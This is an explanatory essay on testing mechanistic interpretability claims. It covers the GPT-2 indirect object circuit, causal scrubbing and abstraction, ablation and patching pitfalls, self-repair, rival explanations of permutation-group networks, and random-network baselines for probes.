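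The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the name to avoid or its position. To find out which, Wang and colleagues made sentences that changed only one of the two, and patched activations from them into the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name at the same position did less than 8% as much. So these earlier heads mainly supply the position. The experiment supports this specific role because it also tested a change that should have little effect if the explanation is right.

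Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. One of them, faithfulness, requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the full model. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's value.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. If researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, both should suffer equally. For a set of heads K, the incompleteness score is

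|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model. The score was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. They then searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to K, and found sets with a score as high as 3.09, almost the size of the original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

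Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be needed. A head passes if removing it changes the result after some chosen set of other heads has been removed. Removing each head this way changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, an undemanding standard.

Faithfulness alone would have been a poor guide. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was only about 0.1 from the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

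Later studies have used the circuit as a standard test case, and much of what they found concerns the reliability of the tests themselves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found two that could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task, GPT-2 small was right on 79.7% of the prompts. This is lower than the 99.3% above, which counts only how often the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of head and their roles, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did it. An automated interpretability system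 could therefore appear to discover this circuit when it is only repeating what was in its training data.

### Testing what the parts compute

The 26 heads would have kept 87% of the logit difference whatever roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to them. In two more general methods, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, researchers start from a full account of the proposed computation and work out which changes should and should not affect the output.

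Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, describes a method in which researchers write their explanation as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network. In the paper's example, a network takes three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part C does nothing relevant, and part D checks whether either condition holds.

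The first number is greater than 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on the second input should work equally well in a run on the first. B's activation should not, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. Researchers can swap D's activation, because each input meets at least one of the two conditions, and they can take C's from any input. The same reasoning applies to what each part receives. If A depends only on the first number, researchers can give it second and third numbers from another input.

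The algorithm works back from the output towards the input, making every swap the explanation permits and choosing each substitute at random. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's average performance under the swaps with its normal performance. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change. A vague explanation permits few swaps within the parts it identifies as important, so it passes the test more easily. Researchers can add detail step by step to see where performance drops. Redwood Research did this with a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. One hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while another head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero.

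Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs, never with zeros or averages. Redwood Research argues that when researchers call a part unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work equally well after any change to it. Using an activation from a random other input removes any such information but keeps the activation's other usual properties. An acknowledged weakness is that the method tests only whether a part's activations sort inputs into the same groups as the proposed step. It therefore cannot distinguish a part that computes "greater than 3" from one that computes "not greater than 3", because both sort inputs identically.

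*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a broader theory, also called causal abstraction. The theory treats the network as a detailed causal model with many variables, and the proposed algorithm as a simpler causal model with a few (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Researchers want to know whether the simpler model faithfully summarizes the detailed one.

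Researchers can test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by using interchange interventions, which patch activations in the network and make the matching change in the algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might first compute S = a + b, store S in a certain group of neurons, and then add c. A researcher could test this with a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, replacing the base's S with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base input, patches those neurons with their activations from the source, and checks whether the output is 12. If the neurons actually stored b + c, the output would be 1 + 12 = 13. If they had no effect on the output, it would be 6.

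Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that 100% would mean the algorithm faithfully explains the network under the interventions performed. Researchers seldom reach 100%. Wu and colleagues cite about 85% for an account of how Alpaca, a 2023 language model, solves a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used to find the account.

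The researchers also have to decide which activations to match with S. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the early versions, because a researcher who guesses wrong can miss a structure that is there. Distributed alignment search replaces the guess with training, which looks for one or more directions in the activations such that swapping the activations along them makes the network behave as the algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues describe a small network that carried out a simple symbolic procedure exactly, although no individual neurons corresponded to the procedure's steps.

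The 2025 theory treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. It also covers interventions that modify a part's existing computation instead of replacing it. Geiger and colleagues use it to describe patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms. These shared terms help researchers state their claims precisely, but they don't show that any particular claim is true.

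### Scores that depend on the type of ablation

The 87% score for the GPT-2 circuit depends on choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them, what value to substitute, and at which positions in the text to substitute it. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

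Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 circuit. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every position in the text rather than at specific positions. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The test closest to Wang and colleagues' claim ablated connections at specific positions. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

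The result also varied between sentences. Scores were higher when the sentence named John first, and the middle half of scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent because the full model barely preferred one name, which made the divisor close to zero. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which is more stable but hides the sentences on which the circuit and the model disagree.

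Patching has similar problems. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, replacing a name or subject with a similar one and adding random noise to its representation. For factual prompts in a larger GPT-2 model, adding noise had suggested that recall is concentrated in the early-to-middle MLP layers. The peak in those layers was two to five times lower when they replaced the words instead.

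On the indirect object task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. Noise made one duplicate token head seem harmful, although other evidence shows that the head helps. This is probably because noise puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one, so the noise had disrupted the name movers themselves.

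Researchers can miss a component entirely because of the measure they choose. After one of the corruptions, the probability of the right name was only 0.03, so a negative name mover, a head that works against the right name, could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it also ignores heads that raise the logits of all names equally.

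Ablations that give conflicting results may still be sound, because different ablations often test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose program is known. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the connection seems essential. Neither result is wrong, and which one is relevant depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, in GPT-2, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation suits one who takes that decision for granted.

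Some of the disagreement disappears if researchers match the test to the claim, as Miller and colleagues recommend, for example by ablating connections to test a claim about connections. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, and trying several words. When they corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, but when they corrupted the first two names, almost every variant found all three. They also report that every head they detected by corrupting the second "John" belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. So the circuit's membership seems fairly secure, but the 87% is much less so. The Fermilab physicists made an allowance for their choice between two models of a stray magnetic field, but the 87% has no similar allowance for the choice of ablation.

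### Compensation by other parts

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in the last layers began to copy the name. They had expected the circuit to fail. A researcher who had started with this experiment might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common such compensation is. They first calculated how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, called its direct effect. They then ablated the head and measured how far the logit fell. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere have made up the other 0.3. Using ordinary text instead of a special task, they found compensation for many heads in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was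 usually partial and very irregular. On some tokens the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the compensation is an arithmetic effect of layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the transformer computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls and everything that remains is scaled up. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the divisor falls by about 2%, the rescaling adds about 0.3 to the logit, which offsets most of the loss from removing a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of the compensation on average, though they treat the number as rough.

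Another source is neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In both cases, the network has no repair mechanism that detects damage.

The backup name movers seem to be different. Wang and colleagues suspected that they result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing removed. When they gave these heads the residual stream as it was before the name movers added their output, the backup heads started copying. One possible explanation is that several heads can copy the name, the earliest usually does, and its output keeps the later ones from copying. If so, "backup" describes how these heads behave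 in one experiment better than it describes their function.

Ablation is an unreliable measure of how much a part matters because other parts can compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda think this is often acceptable in circuit searches, where researchers only have to decide whether a part belongs in the circuit. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating their effects by a third would seldom change the decision. This argument is reasonable when compensation is partial, but compensation for ablated name movers can be almost complete. Researchers can reduce the problem by holding the normalisation fixed, avoiding zero ablation, or patching particular paths.

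Researchers can also remove several parts at once. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists did this with a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When they briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The comparison showed that each side can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to a network in their completeness test, which is the test their circuit failed.

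### The subspace patching illusion

Compensation can make an important part look unimportant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite error, in which a patch changes the output as predicted through a route that the network does not normally use. It can arise when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole part. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_source and p_base measure how far the two activations extend along it, the patched activation is

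base activation + (p_source − p_base) × v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units. The first unit holds x but does not affect the output. The second is always 0 and has an output weight of 2. The third holds x and has an output weight of 1. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

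Now suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first unit and the second. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction transfers half of that difference to the second unit. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The researcher might conclude that this direction carries x, even though in normal use the first unit never affects the output and the second never varies.

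Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for the position signal in the layer 8 MLP (counting from zero), which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little, but the search still found a direction that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% when patched. After they removed the component of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the MLP's entire activation raised the logit difference by 8%. Such directions are easy to find because at least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP have no effect on its output.

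The same search succeeded in the residual stream just after that layer. Patching the direction it found there reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, so on average the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. The reduction was 127.5% without the component that has no effect on the name movers, and 123.6% when Makelov and colleagues patched the entire stream. They had also calculated, without this search, which direction most affects where the name movers attend. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for random ones. These results are good evidence for the position signal that Wang and colleagues had described.

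Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They show that in the three-unit network, the test would also classify the third unit as spurious, even though it carries x. Removing the component that does not affect the output leaves only a fifth of the patch's effect, and the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. A large drop in the effect after this removal therefore does not prove that a direction is spurious. They also note that the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing.

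Makelov and colleagues answer both points. They acknowledge that the labels in the three-unit network are artificial, since rotating the coordinates swaps the genuine direction and the spurious one. But in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also argue that a part can be important without changing the answer on its own. Three parts that each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer reliably.

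Wu and colleagues are right that no single check is conclusive. But the MLP direction fails several checks that the residual stream direction passes. The MLP result would have misled anyone who looked only at the logit difference. Researchers can guard against this by patching the whole component as well as the direction, and by confirming that earlier components write to the direction and later ones read from it. Looking in the residual stream is also safer than looking in an MLP, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given position has to pass through the residual stream.

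### The reach of a passed test

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that should cause errors. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that appears twice, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

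The prediction was correct, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their account did not cover this, because only the subject's name appeared twice in the sentences they used to develop it.

When an intervention has the predicted effect, researchers have learned only that this change to this network alters the output in this way on the inputs they tried. That is direct causal evidence, which observing the activations could not provide. But even an interchange accuracy of 100% on sentences from 15 templates would not show what happens with a sixteenth, and a different algorithm might predict the same results on the first 15.

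## Can rival explanations pass the same tests?

Two algorithms can give the same output for every input and still work differently. Exclusive or (XOR), for example, returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A machine could compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Recording the machine's inputs and outputs would not show which formula it uses.

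Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. Inputs and outputs alone don't show which of the two XOR algorithms a network uses, but researchers can also look at the intermediate steps, where the algorithms differ. When A and B are both 1, the "A or B" step in one algorithm gives 1, while the "A and not B" and "B and not A" steps in the other both give 0. A researcher who can read and change a network's activations might therefore hope to tell the algorithms apart.

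### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on XOR and similar tasks. The networks were small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidate explanations, and the main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried both strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use.

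Méloux and colleagues use the term "where then what" for the strategy of finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then working out what its parts compute. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no errors. For each of these, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

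In the "what then where" approach, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. The match is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after corresponding internal values are swapped in both. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

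As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with "where then what" and from 8 to 3,700 with "what then where". Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment of an algorithm to neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The numbers fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, but only up to about four. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the group could enumerate circuits only in the last few layers, where it found 3,209.

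These totals overstate the problem, because many of the explanations barely differ. One circuit in another XOR network had 24 labellings. In some, the last neuron computes "not P", and in others it computes "Q and not P", where P and Q are its inputs. The two gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in that network. The same network matched four algorithms perfectly, but two of these are the same formula rewritten, using the same neurons and differing only in which of a neuron's values counts as 1.

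Other labellings conflict. If a neuron has three levels of activation, a researcher can count the middle level as 0 or as 1, and the choice changes which logic gate the neuron seems to be. Both labellings fit, perhaps because the neuron is not really a logic gate. In such cases, the ambiguity comes partly from the terms used in the explanation.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people change it, even if other explanations do so equally well. Researchers who want a single explanation could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments size did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask why one extra neuron should rule out a quite different explanation.

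The pragmatic view works as long as the rival explanations agree on whatever someone needs to know. *Position* (McCormick, 2026), a paper about using machine learning for scientific discovery, applies identifiability to questions instead of whole mechanisms. A question is identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. All 24 labellings give the same output when A and B are both 1, so the question of what the output is in that case is identified. They disagree about which gate the last neuron computes, so that question is not identified. Non-uniqueness matters more when rival explanations disagree about what the network will do on a new input or after a change to its internals.

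### A dispute about permutations

Two research groups reached conflicting explanations of the same kind of network, which is trained to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 of these permutations, and doing one after another is always equivalent to a single permutation in the set. With this rule for combining them, the permutations form the group S₅. The network has one hidden layer, takes two permutations, a and b, and outputs the combined permutation ab. After training on some of the 14,400 possible pairs, it also gets the rest right.

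Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. Such an assignment is called a representation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. The input layer looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
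2. The hidden neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer calculates the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

The evidence was strong by the usual standards of the field. In the main network studied, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing ρ(ab) for the more important of the network's two representations raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the hidden layer, where they have no further use under this account, made no difference.

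Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps to check a simple fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the right-hand permutation, which acts first, moves that object to position k, and the left-hand permutation moves whatever is in position j to position 1. The object ends up in position 1 only if j and k are the same. In an idealised neuron, the two permutations contribute these numbers:

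| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the right-hand permutation, if k is this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the left-hand permutation, if j is this position | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The contributions cancel exactly when j = k. If both are 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If k is 4 and j is 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so a positive output rules out the move from 5 to 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed gives a positive output when the first neuron's sum is negative. Together, the checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final position identify the permutation. This explanation is called the coset account because mathematicians call a set such as "all permutations that move position 5 to position 2" a coset.

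Stander and colleagues found some coset pattern in more than 99% of neurons. When they deleted the neurons without one, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm, as expected if the contributions have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of negative sums, reduced the loss. They called this "a very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict.

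They also reinterpreted the earlier evidence, arguing that the logits follow the pattern of traces because the trace is correlated with the number of cosets that two permutations share. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices.

### Interventions that did not discriminate

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, who are not the Wu and colleagues who defended distributed alignment search, showed that these interventions could not confirm the coset account. They repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results were nevertheless similar:

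| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left contribution only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with lower loss | 99.88%, with lower loss |

The identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 explains the absolute value result. In these networks, the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, so a network that already answers correctly becomes more confident.

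Wu and colleagues then examined the weights more closely and found that each earlier group had described a real property of individual neurons. A neuron's weights belong to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and they are nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Together these properties imply a more specific structure. Apart from one with one-by-one matrices, the representation that the networks learn most often has 4 × 4 matrices, which act on five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Permuting the five objects permutes the five points. In the simplest case, the network has one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, b and b′, and its score for answer z to inputs x and y is

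score(z) = − Σ [bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′] × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

where the sum runs over all the pairs and a is a fixed direction. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing, and the first bracket is largest when b and b′ are the same point. For those pairs the ReLU term is 0, so the largest values subtract nothing from the score. A wrong answer moves some of the large values onto pairs that do count, and its score falls.

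This account explains how ReLU neurons could do the work of a matrix multiplication, a step that Chughtai and colleagues had left as a black box. It also determines weights that the coset account had left open, and it explains why the networks in the earlier results learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the more common representation and 10 for the other, so a circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. This match with the frequencies is good evidence for the account, because Wu and colleagues do not mention the frequencies when they describe how they found the circuit.

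Wu and colleagues also used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for 100 trained networks. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. Many of the networks without a guarantee visibly departed from the formula, for instance because the direction *a* varied between neurons. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, since some pessimistic steps in their calculation for the coset explanation may have been unnecessary. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

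Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe both earlier accounts as partly correct and use the dispute to argue for shared auditing standards. Both earlier papers had passed peer review and included ablations, but ablations are weak evidence about what a network's parts compute.

These networks memorise their training examples within a few hundred steps but typically take tens of thousands more to generalise, a delay known as grokking. In the more recent *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) predicted before training where the input weights would end up. They used only the table of combined permutations to calculate a 16-dimensional region, out of 120 dimensions. In 20 ordinary training runs, a median of 90.5% of the weights' squared size ended up in that region, compared with 13.3% expected by chance. In eight of the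 runs the share was only between 33% and 58%, but those networks still generalised fully.

The theory allowed two such regions, and all 20 runs favoured the same one. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, but the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a possible reason. Although their prediction was precise and made in advance, it does not help to choose between the matrix and coset accounts, because both imply it. The 16 dimensions correspond to the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix, and the coset patterns lie in the same region.

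### Alignment maps that are too flexible

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Distributed alignment search uses directions in the activations, so its map is linear. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can match almost any algorithm to a network if the map can be any nonlinear function.

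Suppose, for example, that a hidden layer in the XOR network has a different activation for each of the four possible inputs. An unrestricted map can recover the input from the activation and then calculate "A or B", "A and not B" or any other step. When a researcher changes that step in the algorithm, the map only has to return an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's new output. Both XOR algorithms could then score 100%, but the map would be doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

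Lan and colleagues write that causal abstraction can become "too permissive to be informative". The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the map, for example to linear functions. This makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant quantities linearly, which a high score does not by itself confirm. If the assumption is wrong, the search may miss a real mechanism. An interchange accuracy of 100% therefore means little unless researchers also say which maps they allowed and why.

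### Do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call assumptions of this kind identification assumptions, meaning the conditions under which the evidence supports one causal claim and not its rivals. Activation patching, for instance, requires that the patch does not act through a route the network normally leaves unused. The subspace patching illusion arises when this condition fails. Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false, which is similar to what economists already expect of one another.

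Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers and a further sample of 30, and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. They also judged that many papers used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true for the claim to hold.

The audit is weaker than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately instead of at random, and only one person coded them. Six of the ten did discuss some of their assumptions, though not in a dedicated section. Two people coded the larger sample of 30 papers from titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can hardly show whether a paper has such a section, so the result is little evidence about the papers' main text. The two coders often disagreed about how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is the level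 expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers relied on a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

Some of the coding is also debatable. Lin and Liu recorded no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2's indirect object circuit. But Wang and colleagues had searched for the sets of heads most likely to show that their circuit was incomplete, and reported that the circuit failed. This tested an important assumption, although they did not label it as a test. The audit shows that prominent papers do not customarily include a dedicated section, but not that researchers ignore the problem.

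### How physicists separate rival theories

Physicists have also had rival theories that fitted the same data. In the early nineteenth century, two theories of light explained why a beam bends when it enters water. In Isaac Newton's theory, light consisted of particles that the water attracted, so they sped up. In the wave theory, light slowed down. If θ₁ is the beam's angle in air and θ₂ its angle in water, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface, the theories give

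particles: sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = (speed in water) / (speed in air)

waves: sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = (speed in air) / (speed in water)

Newton's theory of light and the wave theory both predict that the ratio of the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction is constant, and measurements for light passing from air into water put it at about 1.33. More measurements of angles could not have separated the theories. But they disagreed about the speed of light in water, which no one had yet measured. Light should travel about a third faster in water than in air if Newton was right, and about a quarter slower if the wave theory was. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light is slower in water.

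Pierre Duhem later used this experiment to illustrate his argument about auxiliary assumptions. Foucault had shown that light could not consist of particles that move as Newton assumed, but he had not ruled out every particle theory. Albert Einstein proposed a different one in 1905, and physicists now describe light with a quantum theory that includes both particle and wave behaviour.

McCormick gives a similar case from medicine. Foul air and germs both seemed to explain why people near sewers fell ill, and counting more cases of the same kind would not have decided between them. The germ theory became convincing when new evidence separated exposure to microbes from bad smells.

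Sometimes no experiment can separate two descriptions. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. Most physicists treat them as two ways of writing one theory. Two XOR formulas that differ only in which value counts as 1 are a similar case. Two XOR algorithms are more like the rival theories of light if one computes "A or B" as an intermediate step and the other computes "A and not B", because their intermediate values can differ for the same input.

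Foucault's measurement could distinguish between the theories of light because each implied a definite speed in water. By contrast, Chughtai and colleagues had not specified how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so their matrix account did not predict whether replacing ReLU with the absolute value would raise or lower the loss. Stander and colleagues thought the replacement gave evidence against that account, but neither a rise nor a fall in the loss could have refuted it.

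## How is a real mechanism told from an artefact of the method?

The networks that combine permutations get the answers right, so they must contain some mechanism, and the dispute was about which one. An analysis can also seem to reveal a mechanism where there is none. In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. By the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain was significantly related to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis yields an explanation of a system that certainly contains no relevant mechanism.

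The neuroscientists got their result by testing many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers face the same problem, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. Suppose a researcher screens 10,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for a connection with lying and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. If no feature has such a connection, about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 will pass anyway. If 150 pass, roughly two thirds are probably false, and the researcher may not be able to tell which from their p-values. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below one in a million, which keeps the chance of any false positives under 1% but discards real effects that are weak.

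### Random networks as a baseline

A stricter threshold removes coincidences, but not real effects that have nothing to do with what the network learned. Probes often produce such effects. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. Even a network with random weights scrambles the words of the review without destroying them, so a probe can learn to recognise the patterns that "wonderful" and "dull" produce in the activations. If the probe then does much better than guessing, researchers may wrongly conclude that the network has learned to represent the property.

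*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the trained network with a null model, usually the same network with random weights. The researcher randomises the weights B times, applies the whole method to each random network, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches.

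The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better on the trained model than on 100 random versions of it. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already present in the input words and survives a pass through random layers, so finding it there is little evidence of what training added.

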